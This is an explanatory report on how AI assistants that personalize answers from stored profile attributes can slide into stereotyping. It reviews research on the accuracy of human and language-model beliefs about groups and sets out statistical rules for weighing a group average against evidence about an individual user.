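# When personalizing an assistant from profile attributes becomes stereotyping

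## User profiles, group averages and stereotypes

Personalization in an AI assistant means adapting an answer to the person asking. Two people who ask the same question about back pain may get different answers because the assistant has different facts about them. Some facts are about one person only; for example, she flies from Lyon, or he dislikes long emails. Others, called profile attributes, place the user in a group, such as people over 65, nurses, Muslims or people with diabetes. A profile attribute changes an answer only through a belief about what people in the group tend to need, want or understand. This belief often helps the user. A doctor asking about a drug can use the pharmacology, and a person with coeliac disease needs recipes without wheat. At other times the user gets an answer meant for an imagined typical member of the group, which is commonly called stereotyping.

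### How an assistant comes to hold profile attributes

The simplest way for an assistant to get profile attributes is for the user to state them. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends that users write their role into the settings, for example "I'm a finance manager", and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that such text applies immediately to all chats. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher" and "Always give me vegetarian recipes". The model can follow the recipe instruction without assuming anything about what vegetarians are like. The teaching example only names a group, so the model has to infer what English teachers want, which might be grammatical terms, lesson plans, or nothing special if the question is about a leaking tap.

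Memory features also collect what users mention in passing. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, released in April 2024, mostly relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement of June 2026, describes a newer system in which a background process summarizes the user from many past chats without being asked. It revises the summary over time, so after July the Singapore trip is described in the past tense. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can now include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

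Claude saves memory as a set of topics while the user chats, and the feature is on by default for free users and individual subscribers. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the contents as the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to communicate. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which draws on more personal data by letting Gemini use a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward (2026) notes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that these connections stay off until the user turns them on. By contrast, Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* explains that the setting for using past chats was on by default when Google extended it to all users in Canada.

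The companies differ in how they handle attributes that people regard as sensitive. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, race, ethnicity, religious belief, politics or gender identity. Users can switch these topics on, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is useful to remember when a user asks for a week of recipes. Even then, Claude does not store criminal history or immigration status. Gemini, in Woodward's words, "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about data such as health, though it will discuss such data on request. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information if the user shares it. Anthropic does not list age or occupation as sensitive, and Claude routinely saves occupation.

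An assistant can also personalize from attributes that nobody gave it for that purpose. OpenAI uses a system to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as general conversation topics, hours of use and the age of the account. OpenAI acknowledges in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that the system makes mistakes. It can move an account into the teenage version even when the user has given a date of birth, and an adult moved there by mistake can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. Language models can also guess attributes informally from a name, a turn of phrase or a mention of grandchildren. Changing an answer because of such a guess is called implicit personalization.

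Users can review and delete much of what these systems store about them, and can start a chat that does not use it. But they cannot always tell which information influenced an answer. OpenAI cautions that the sources ChatGPT lists under a reply may not show everything that influenced it.

### How an attribute changes the answer

A language model computes its reply from the text it receives, called its context, so the simplest way to personalize the reply is to put text about the user before the request. When a user asks about a spreadsheet error, for example, the software sends the model general instructions, a line such as "the user is a finance manager", the conversation so far, and then the question. The model is the same for every user, but the line about finance will tend to shift the reply's vocabulary, examples and level of detail toward what usually accompanied such lines in the training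 data.

A few lines about a person fit in a model's context, but a decade of email does not. Venkatachary (2026) notes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos can exceed by orders of magnitude the million tokens (fragments of words) that Gemini 3 takes in at once. So the system searches first and puts only the items that seem relevant into the context. When a user asks about restaurants near the hotel for an upcoming trip, Gemini looks up the booking, the flight times and past restaurant reservations. Claude searches old chats in a similar way, and OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the response.

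Software thus determines what is relevant, and it can get this wrong. Venkatachary describes known failures. A user who asks what socks to buy is shown only running socks because they have a marathon coming up. After reading an email about someone's employment, the model anchors its answers on their job as a software engineer. Woodward adds that Gemini might conclude from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a user loves golf, when he actually loves his son, who plays. The sock and golf examples are errors about one person, drawn from that person's own data. The employment example is closer to stereotyping, since the model classifies the user by occupation and lets that influence answers on other subjects.

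Another method, more common in research than in these product descriptions, uses a reward model, a second model that scores each candidate answer. Developers usually train it on pooled ratings from many people. Researchers have built versions that also take in a particular user's past ratings or profile, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. The system then returns the highest-scoring candidate, or the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score high. If the profile contains little besides age and gender, the score for "this user" is in effect a score for people of that age and gender.

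### Group averages, stereotypes and evidence about a person

A group average, or base rate, is either how common a trait is in a group or the group's mean on some scale. If 30 of the 100 members of a choir can read music, the base rate of music-reading in that choir is 30 percent, even if nobody has counted.

A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like, such as that librarians are quiet or that teenagers are good with phones. The belief may match the group average, differ from it, or concern something nobody has measured.

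Individuating information is evidence about a particular person, such as a librarian's neighbours having heard her play drums in a metal band. *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, a review of social psychology research, contrasts it with stereotypic information and discusses the controversy over whether people can use stereotypic information rationally when they judge someone.

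Diagnosticity is how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a judgment. One can measure it by dividing how often the evidence appears when the conclusion is true by how often it appears when the conclusion is false. If visitors carry wet umbrellas on 60 percent of rainy days and 2 percent of dry ones, the ratio is 30, so a wet umbrella is strong evidence of rain. If they carry briefcases on 40 percent of both rainy and dry days, the ratio is 1, so a briefcase is no evidence either way. Group membership can likewise be strong evidence for one question and little or none for another. Being a nurse is strong evidence that someone can take a pulse, but hardly any evidence of whether they like jazz.

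### The dispute over the word "stereotype"

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a stereotype must be false by definition. The philosopher Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, collects the competing definitions. Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly wrote in 1935 that a stereotype is a fixed impression that "conforms very little to the facts it pretends to present". The sociologist Michael Pickering says the usual complaint is that people overgeneralize by attributing a trait to everyone in a group. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as "false or misleading generalizations" that people hold in a way largely immune to counterevidence. The psychologist Lee Jussim, by contrast, defines a stereotype as just a set of beliefs about the personal attributes of a social group.

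The definition of a stereotype has mattered in court. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made it harder for an unmarried American father than for an unmarried American mother to pass citizenship to a child born abroad. The government argued, among other things, that mothers are more likely to form a caring bond with the child. Justice Kennedy held that this was not a stereotype because mothers clearly do have a better chance of forming that bond. In dissent, Justice O'Connor wrote that gender stereotypes may be true of most individuals, and that the law can forbid relying on a stereotype even when evidence supports it. Showing that a generalization is accurate therefore answers a charge of stereotyping under Kennedy's definition but not under O'Connor's.

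People who object to a generalization can also rely on the definition of stereotypes as false. Beeghly retells a story in which Jussim told his Jewish in-laws that he was studying the accuracy of stereotypes and gave the belief about Jewish wealth as an example of an accurate one. His in-laws, who took calling a belief a stereotype to mean denying it, accused him of spreading anti-Semitic propaganda.

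Still, there are good reasons to leave falsehood out of the definition of a stereotype. *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate* argues that social scientists cannot define beliefs about groups as inaccurate and then treat their own beliefs about groups as accurate. Some versions of the definition would also disqualify nearly all existing research on stereotypes, because a study would first have to show that the belief it examined was false.

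It is also hard to say what would make a stereotype false, because people seldom attach a number to one. They use what linguists call generics, sentences such as "older people struggle with computers" that have no "all", "most" or "some". Beeghly reports two truth conditions proposed by Ariel Cohen. On the absolute reading, the sentence is true if at least half of older people struggle. On the relative reading, it is true if they struggle at a higher rate than other people. If 30 percent of people over 65 and 10 percent of younger adults struggled (invented figures), the sentence would be false on the absolute reading and true on the relative one, and no further survey would settle which the speaker meant. Jussim claims that stereotypes are accurate, but the psychologists Bian and Cimpian argue that his evidence about people's statistical estimates is largely irrelevant if stereotypes are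 generic beliefs.

"Stereotype" here means any belief about what the members of a group are like, true or false. Defining stereotypes as false would rule out the hardest case for profile attributes, in which an assistant acts on a true stereotype and may still be treating the user badly. *What is a Stereotype?* (2015) defends the descriptive view, which allows for true stereotypes, against the main objection that it drops the common-sense idea that stereotyping is always objectionable.

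In this report, "stereotyping" means treating a person by a belief about their group when that is a mistake or a wrong. The definition leaves open which conditions make it so. Beeghly's 2025 book on the subject, as summarized by Puddifoot (2026) in *Book Review*, uses the verb neutrally: to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership". By that usage, an assistant that gives a doctor the pharmacology is stereotyping, harmlessly. This report uses the narrower meaning because most people who use the word are making a complaint, and "personalizing from a profile attribute" already covers the neutral act.

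### A 68-year-old user and her photos

A user who told an assistant some weeks ago that she is 68 now asks, without mentioning her age, how to move her photos to a new laptop. The assistant has to decide how much technical detail to give. It could answer in three lines, telling her to sign in to the same cloud account on the new laptop or copy the picture folder across using an external drive. It could also give twelve steps that explain what a folder is and warn her not to unplug the drive too soon. The short answer leaves her stuck if she is new to computers. But if she spent thirty years running databases, the long one wastes her time, and she may well guess that the assistant chose it because of her age.

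When a 68-year-old user asks for help with her photo library, her age is the profile attribute. The group average is how comfortable people of about that age are with this sort of task, and the stereotype is the belief that they find it hard. Her request may also contain individuating information, meaning information about her in particular. A user who asks where to click to see her pictures probably knows less about computers than one who asks whether she can copy the whole library over the home network from the command line, and either wording is better evidence of what she can follow than her age.

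Memory could help her without the assistant assuming anything about older people. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks what to buy for underwater flash photography, and ChatGPT names exact products because it has saved which camera and housing they use. For her, an assistant could similarly save where the photos are now and which laptop she bought.

Whether the twelve-step answer would be stereotyping depends on six questions. Is the belief about older people and computers accurate? How much should the assistant still rely on that belief once she has shown what she knows? How much does being 68 predict about any one person? Was her age relevant to a question about photos? Would older users as a group get better or worse help if assistants used their age? Could the simpler answer be unfair to her even if the guess behind it was good?

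## How accurate beliefs about groups are

If the belief that older people find computers hard is false, an assistant has no reason to simplify an answer for a 68-year-old. Psychologists have compared many beliefs about groups with measurements of those groups and found a good number to be accurate, though less so when researchers test one person's beliefs at a time. Recent studies have made the same comparison for language models, which often get the size of group differences badly wrong.

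### Checking a belief against a measurement

To test a belief, a researcher asks a question whose answer can be checked against figures, such as "What percentage of Asian Americans complete college?" The researcher then compares the answer with a criterion, meaning a trustworthy measurement of the same thing, such as census data on college completion.

The simplest comparison is the discrepancy, or how far the estimate lies from the criterion. A correlation measures whether a set of estimates rises and falls with the true figures. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when the estimates rise by a constant amount for each one-point rise in the true figures. Suppose women make up 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the workers in four occupations, and someone guesses 35, 45, 55 and 65. The correlation is 1 because the guesses rise by 10 points for every 20-point rise in the true figures. But the guesser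 thinks the occupations differ half as much as they do, and two of the four guesses are 15 points off.

Jussim and his colleagues count an estimate as accurate if it falls within 10 percentage points of the criterion, or within a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary around their average). They count it as inaccurate if it is off by more than 20 points or half a standard deviation, and as a mixture in between. They count a correlation as accurate if it is at least .40 and inaccurate if it is below .25.

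Measured accuracy also depends on whose belief the researcher tests. Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the example of a teacher who asks 30 students to estimate the graduation rates of five demographic groups. A researcher can test a shared belief by correlating the class's average estimates with census figures, or a personal belief by using one student's estimates instead. Shared beliefs usually correlate more strongly with the census figures because, in the average, one student's overestimate cancels another's underestimate.

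### What the studies found

In 2015 Jussim, Jarret Crawford and Rachel Rubinstein reviewed more than 50 studies of this kind. The table gives the percentage of correlations above .50 in studies whose criterion matched the group people were asked about.

| Beliefs about | Shared beliefs above .50 | Personal beliefs above .50 |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| US political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
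| National character | 43% | no data |
| Other groups, such as occupations and college majors | 96% | 63% |

Jussim (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, uses the results in the left-hand column to rank stereotype accuracy among the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology. He complains that the field ignores this evidence or dismisses it as unimportant. Only about 5 percent of effects in the field exceed a correlation of .50. The comparison somewhat favors the accuracy studies, because they correlate a belief with the thing it is about, while most social psychology studies look for the influence of one thing on another.

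The personal correlations in the right-hand column are lower. Jussim says that about half of them exceed .50. This is a fair summary for gender but not for race, where 18 percent exceed .50 and fewer than half exceed .30. A person who acts on a racial stereotype acts on a personal belief, which may be inaccurate even when the average belief across people is accurate.

Beliefs about American political groups can correlate highly with the truth and still be far off. People know which party leans which way on an issue, but they typically overstate the gap by half a standard deviation or more, and the strongest partisans overstate it most. One party can also misjudge the other by much more than it is misjudged. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about buying environmentally friendly products and then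 guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, enough to mistake moderate supporters for opponents, while Republicans misjudged Democrats by only 0.24.

*Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a newer synthesis on gender by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, who collected 57 studies published between 1975 and 2021. Across 673 comparisons, people correctly judged whether men or women were higher on a trait 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The average correlation between believed and actual differences was .77 for shared beliefs and .54 for individuals' beliefs.

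Eagly and Hall found that people judged the direction of gender differences more accurately than their size. People underestimated differences in occupations, cognitive abilities and academic performance, and overestimated differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. *Perceived Versus Meta-Analytic Effect Sizes*, which had earlier compared people's beliefs with pooled research findings, also concluded that people do not uniformly exaggerate gender differences. This pattern is a problem for an assistant because beliefs about personality and attitudes are the ones most likely to influence its tone or choice of examples.

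### Objections to the accuracy findings

The correlation between people's beliefs about groups and the measured differences depends on which traits the researcher chooses. If a questionnaire about men and women includes height and the share of nurses who are female, almost anyone will score well, whatever they believe about patience or ambition. The result also depends on how each trait is measured, because differences between men and women are often large on broad psychological measures and small on the narrow indicators that make them up. Jussim answers that the findings cover many groups, beliefs, laboratories and decades, which makes a lucky choice of questions an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. But the findings don't show that untested beliefs are accurate, and an assistant needs many of those. For example, a census can show how many people over 65 own a laptop, but not how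 many of them want instructions in twelve steps rather than three.

Self-reports are a doubtful standard for judging the accuracy of beliefs about groups. Beliefs about national character appear least accurate when researchers compare them with people's descriptions of their own personality. In studies with loosely matched samples, only 4 percent of the correlations between shared beliefs and self-reports exceed .50. Yet when Steven Heine and colleagues used behaviour as the criterion in 2008, they found national stereotypes highly accurate. One possible reason for the conflict is that people rate themselves against those around them. Someone in a very punctual country may call herself average, so her answer doesn't reflect a difference that a visitor would notice. Jussim and his co-authors say the conflict remains poorly understood. Self-reports could also make a gender stereotype look more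 accurate than it is, if men and women describe themselves the way they think men and women are supposed to be.

Another weakness is that some studies ask about a whole group but check the answers against whichever members are at hand, often undergraduates. In these studies, the figure for shared beliefs about gender drops from 94 to 80 percent, and for the miscellaneous groups from 96 to 50. Jussim and his colleagues reply that this mismatch probably makes beliefs look less accurate than they are, since a correct belief about African Americans in general may not fit the students at one university. The narrow range of people whose beliefs researchers test is harder to explain away. Most are Western, and every political study in the 2015 review took place in the United States.

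Eagly's own work concerns where the differences come from. In a 2026 study of many nations, she, Christa Nater and others found that the belief that women are the more caring sex was stronger where women were more concentrated in jobs such as teaching. "Gender stereotypes are not fiction," Eagly says in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026); they represent what people observe every day. But in SPSP's *Gender stereotypes over time*, she says such beliefs also foster the division of roles they come from. Nater concludes in University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026) that campaigns against gender stereotypes will probably succeed only as the positions of women and men become equal.

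A difference between groups is real even if its cause is social, so a belief about it can still be accurate. But that accuracy depends on place and time. A belief about women and work that is accurate in one country may be wrong about a user in another, and text written decades ago may describe a division of labour that has since changed.

Bian and Cimpian doubt that people's percentage estimates matter much. They cite an experiment by Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues in which these estimates helped predict what people expected of an unfamiliar member of a category, but whether people accepted the generic sentence was a better predictor, with an effect 53 percent larger. Jussim replies in the SPSP post that Bian and Cimpian offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He also argues, correctly, that people must have some grasp of the statistics because their estimates plainly bear some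 relation to the real figures. But a person can give a researcher a good estimate and still fall back on "older people struggle with computers" when a customer walks in, so the two sides may be describing different situations.

### From a true average to one person

According to Jussim and his colleagues, the common complaint that stereotypes do not fit everyone in a group is irrelevant to their accuracy. The belief that Alaska is colder than Massachusetts is about yearly averages, so one mild day in Juneau does not refute it. This reasoning works for beliefs about groups, but an assistant answers one user at a time, which is more like packing for a single day in Juneau. A true average helps more when the difference between groups is large compared with the variation within them.

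If two groups of equal size differ by half a standard deviation in their average on a trait such as ease with computers, a gap that psychologists conventionally call medium, group membership explains 5.9 percent of the variance in that trait. To see why, assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each group's average is then 0.25 from the overall average. Variance is the average squared distance from the overall average, so the gap between the groups contributes 0.25², or 0.0625, and the spread within them contributes 1. The share explained by group membership is therefore 0.0625 / 1.0625. For any gap *d* between two equal groups, the share is *d*² / (*d*² + 4).

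Someone who sees only a person's score and has to guess their group does best by guessing "higher group" for every score above the midpoint between the two groups' averages, and "lower group" otherwise. The midpoint is a quarter of a standard deviation below the higher group's average, and 59.9 percent of a bell curve lies above that point, so the guess is right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random guess. An assistant usually knows the group and has to guess whether the person is above or below the midpoint. By symmetry, that guess is also right about 60 percent of the time.

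| Gap between averages (standard deviations) | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 54% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 60% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 84% | 29% |

The last column shows how much the assistant's average error falls when it predicts each person's score from their group's average instead of the overall average. With a medium gap, the error falls by 3 percent. If people in their late sixties were half a standard deviation less at ease with computers than younger adults (an invented figure), an assistant that treated each of them as below the midpoint would misjudge four in ten. Some attributes are far more informative. For example, a person with coeliac disease needs to avoid wheat.

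These figures do not conflict with the high correlations in the accuracy studies. Someone who knew the exact gap between men and women on fifty traits would score a perfect correlation of 1, but if every gap were medium, knowing a person's sex would still leave 94 percent of the variation between people on each trait unexplained. Nautilus' *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, also by Jussim, could confuse readers here because it interprets a correlation of .50 as being right 75 percent of the time. The 75 percent refers to judgments about how groups compare, such as whether a difference is one of the larger or smaller ones on the list, and not to judgments about an individual woman or man.

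Small differences between group averages become conspicuous at the extremes. With averages half a standard deviation apart, about 4 percent of the higher group and 1.2 percent of the lower group score more than two standard deviations above the midpoint. Roughly three-quarters of the people above that level belong to the higher group, so an observer may come to think of the trait as typical of that group, although 96 percent of its members score below that level. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this sort of error the representativeness heuristic, in which people overestimate how common a trait is in a group because it sets the group apart. For example, many people think of the Irish as red-haired, but only about 10 percent of people of Irish descent are, compared with less than 2 percent worldwide.

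### Language models compared with survey data

On American politics, language models mostly get the direction of differences between groups right, but they tend to exaggerate those differences, often more than people do. They do this even though they learn from the writing of millions of people, which one might expect to average out individual errors, as a shared belief does.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten issues from a national election survey. They compared the answers with where Democrats and Republicans placed themselves, and with where human respondents placed the parties. Their measure of exaggeration, γ (gamma), is the distance by which an estimate overshoots a group's real average, away from the other group, divided by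 the true gap between the groups. Human respondents scored 0.44, GPT-4 scored 0.89, and both GPT-3.5 and Gemini scored 1.66. If Republicans really averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3 (invented figures), human respondents with that score would place Republicans at 5.9, and GPT-4 would place them at 6.8.

Part of this overshoot may come from the questions, which asked voters to place themselves but asked the guessers to place "the Democratic Party". A party's platform can be more extreme than its average supporter. But the human guessers faced the same mismatch and overshot less. The scores also varied widely by issue, and one small model, Llama 3 8B, broke the pattern with a negative score on a separate questionnaire about moral values.

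A larger and more recent test also found exaggeration. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a group attribute explained, the same measure as the 6 percent above. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers, the figure reached 67 percent. If there were only two groups of equal size, 1.5 percent would mean their averages were a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and 67 percent would mean they were nearly three standard deviations apart.

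Besides exaggerating differences between groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, put the wrong group at the extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. People with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, but by 74 points in the model's answers. Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, despite being more capable.

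Some of this comes from how Chen and colleagues asked the question. In one version, the model had to give a single answer for each profile. If 55 percent of conservatives and 45 percent of liberals agreed with a statement, a forecaster who knew only those figures and each person's politics would answer "agree" for every conservative and "disagree" for every liberal. Politics would then explain all of the variation in the forecasts but only 1 percent of the variation in people's actual answers. Sonnet stretched the gaps between groups to about two and a half times their real size in this version, and its error would probably be smaller if it reported percentages. In the other version, the models gave a probability for each answer. They matched the overall spread of opinion much better but still put too much weight on group membership.

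Other researchers who asked for whole distributions found an error in the opposite direction. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which used 84 questions from a large political survey, models overstated the disagreement within ideological groups, especially among liberals. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), group membership hardly affected a model's answers. Replacing a respondent's entire demographic identity changed the answers by less than 2 percent of the size of their error, and did not reliably move them towards the new group's real opinions. Race had the weakest effect.

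These results are hard to reconcile completely. The choice of attribute probably matters, since the largest exaggerations in Chen and colleagues' American data involve political views, which people constantly write about in terms of opposing camps. In all the studies, models are poor at judging how much groups differ, even when their answers look accurate overall. *Population Fidelity* (2026) separates knowledge of overall opinion from knowledge of group differences. In 157 of 164 combinations of model and test condition, a rule that ignored demographics and predicted the survey's average for every group was at least as accurate as the model. The models had roughly learned the average opinion but not how opinion varies between groups.

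Models can err in opposite directions about the same group. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with what voters reported about the people they know. Two Llama models and the largest Qwen model gave Republican voters too many Republican contacts, while a smaller Qwen model and Mistral 7B gave them too few. A developer therefore cannot correct for exaggeration by shrinking every group difference by a fixed amount.

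Models also produce differences where none exist. According to the US Census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, yet *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media show women as younger across occupations. The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. Nature Asia (2025) reports that ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average and, when asked to score the résumés, rated older men above the female applicants. Age is an unusually clear measure for testing accuracy because it avoids the doubts about self-reported personality.

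*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether people and models exaggerate group differences when no written stereotype can guide the answer. Participants said what came to mind when they looked at inkblots and abstract paintings. Using only their words, a classifier did little better than chance at telling Democrats from Republicans or men from women. Other participants then guessed what members of each group would see, and the classifier sorted those guesses correctly 57 to 79 percent of the time, a moderate exaggeration. It sorted GPT-4o mini's guesses correctly 71 to nearly 100 percent of the time, and their content bore little relation to what people in the groups had seen. The instructions encouraged exaggeration by falsely stating that research had found group differences, but people read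 the same statement and their guesses kept much more of the variety in the original answers. Both models in the experiment were small and are now old.

Accuracy also depends on which groups a model is describing. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, from the same research, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they value purity. People also judge national character poorly, but a model's errors put a user in Cairo at a greater disadvantage than a user in Chicago, because the model is less accurate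 about Egyptians.

A chatbot's description of a group can be inaccurate and still be more accurate than what a user already believes. In the experiment on environmental attitudes, a chatbot playing a Republican was wrong about Republicans, but much less wrong than the Democrats who talked to it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* found that the conversation made those Democrats' beliefs more accurate. Republicans started out with more accurate beliefs and improved less. The same model could therefore help someone learn about another group but be a poor basis for guessing what a member of that group wants.

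## How evidence about a person should displace the group average

Even an accurate group average is only a starting point for judging one user. The 68-year-old who wants to move her photos gives the assistant evidence about herself with every message, through her wording, follow-up questions and the parts of an answer she ignores. Statisticians have a standard rule for how fast such evidence should replace an assumption based on her age. In experiments, people roughly follow this rule when they state their judgments, but less reliably in quick reactions.

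### The updating rule

Suppose an assistant rates how simple a user wants an answer to be, from 0 (the three-line answer about the photos) to 10 (twelve steps with every term explained). People aged about 68 average 6, but this user's messages average 2 (all figures in this example are invented).

How much the group average should count depends on two variances. The variance within the group, T, measures how much people her age differ in the simplicity they want. The observation noise, S, measures how much a single message differs from its writer's real preference, since anyone can sound more or less expert than they are. If both variances are 4, both standard deviations are 2, so a typical 68-year-old is about 2 points from the group average, and a typical message is about 2 points from its writer's real preference.

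After n observations, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × mean of the observations, where w = S / (S + nT)

"Best" means having the smallest average squared error across members of the group. The group mean and the mean of the person's own observations are each weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by variance. As a guess about one member, the group mean has a precision of 1/T. The mean of n independent observations has a variance of S/n, so its precision is n/S. The group mean's weight is its share of the total precision, (1/T) / (1/T + n/S), which simplifies to S / (S + nT). The remaining expected squared error is ST / (S + nT).

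With one message, w is 4 / (4 + 4), so the estimate lies halfway between 6 and 2. The table continues the example, and its last column shows what happens if the assistant wrongly believes that T is 1.

| Observations | Weight on group mean | Estimate | Expected squared error | Estimate if the assistant believes T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
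| 9 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Under this rule, the group average has the same weight as S/T observations of the user. When S and T are equal, the average for 68-year-olds has the same weight as one message from the user.

The same weights determine how long an inaccurate group average distorts the estimate. If 68-year-olds averaged 4 but the assistant believed they averaged 6, the mistake would raise its estimate by 1 point after one message, 0.4 after four and 0.2 after nine.

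The rule assumes the observations are independent. Four questions typed in a hurry on one frustrating evening may all reflect the same mood, so they should count as fewer than four observations.

### Believing that a group is more uniform than it is

An assistant that is right about the group average can still rely on it for too long if it underestimates how much the members differ. If it believes that T is 1 when T is really 4, it gives the group average the weight of four messages instead of one. After four messages averaging 2, its estimate is still 4. This is homogenization, because the user has asked for a short answer four times and the assistant still places her halfway between the average of her messages and that of 68-year-olds as a group.

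The assistant also underestimates its error. With T set to 1, it calculates an expected squared error of 0.5 after four messages, but the error would average 1.25 across real members of the group. With the right T, it would average 0.8.

Overestimating the differences can also make the assistant less accurate. Suppose people aged 68 are alike, with T at 1, but the assistant's estimate of T is 4. After a single message, it would move halfway to what the message suggests, and its squared error would average 1.25. If it ignored the message, its squared error would average only 1.

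Language models can be badly overconfident about this spread. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a model write a starting estimate for a new user before seeing any of their choices, such as how much a Swiss rail traveller would pay to save an hour. When the researchers also asked for a plausible range, the ranges were so narrow that they had to be widened about sixteen-fold before the estimate adapted to the user's choices as fast as one with a fixed, wide spread. The models that exaggerate differences between political groups may lead to a similar error, because the more of the variation an assistant attributes to group membership, the less it allows for within each group.

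### When a fact makes the group average irrelevant

The weight on the group average approaches zero as S does. If the user writes "just give me the short version", the assistant observes what she wants for this request with almost no noise, and her age adds almost nothing.

A fact about a user can also make the group average irrelevant without directly revealing the user's preference. Suppose age is related to a preference for simple answers only because older people have, on average, used computers less. Once the assistant knows that a user ran databases for thirty years, it no longer needs age as a proxy for experience. It should then give a 68-year-old and a 38-year-old with equal experience the same answer. Statisticians call age and the preference conditionally independent given experience, meaning that once experience is known, age adds no information about the preference.

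A fact about a user should displace the group average only if it bears on the reason the attribute was informative. For example, some older users may want shorter lines and larger type because of their eyesight. A user's thirty years of experience with databases is not evidence about their eyesight, so age remains weak evidence that they want this formatting. The assistant therefore has to apply this test to each judgment separately.

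Most evidence in a conversation is less reliable than a stated preference. Someone who uses the word "folder" correctly might be an expert or might have learned it from her grandson. When evidence is this ambiguous, the group average should keep some weight. Jussim's chapter *Stereotypes and Person Perception* also recommends relying on evidence about the person when it is clear, credible and relevant, combining it with an accurate stereotype when it is ambiguous, and using the stereotype alone when there is no such evidence.

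The chapter illustrates the last case with a 1998 experiment by Brodt and Ross. Students saw photographs of residents of two dormitories, one reputed to be "preppie" and the other "hippie", and predicted their preferences, such as whether they would rather eat at a vegetarian restaurant or a hamburger joint. Predictions that followed the dormitory's reputation matched what residents said about themselves 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for predictions that went against it. The stereotype helped, but a student who always followed it would probably still have misjudged about one resident in three. A dormitory with a reputation may also well attract people who fit it, which makes it a more informative label than age.

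Evidence about the person can also be irrelevant to the question. The fact that a user owns a cat is individuating information, but it is almost useless for estimating their computer skill. In the rule, such a fact has a very large S, so it should barely move the estimate, even if the assistant has saved many facts like it.

### When to ask instead of guessing

The assistant can also get evidence by asking a question, such as "Do you want the quick version or every step?" If the answer is as noisy as one of her messages, it cuts the expected squared error from 4 to 2. A second answer would cut it to 1.33 and a third to 1, so each answer reduces the error by less than the one before.

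A question annoys a user who wanted a three-line answer and has to reply before getting it. Suppose that annoyance is as bad as 1 unit of squared error. The first question is then worth asking because it reduces squared error by 2 units, but the second is not, because it reduces it by only 0.67. In general, the first question reduces squared error by T² / (S + T), so it helps most when members of the group differ a lot (large T) and the answer will be informative (small S). A vague question such as "How are you with computers?", with an S of 36, would reduce it by only 0.4.

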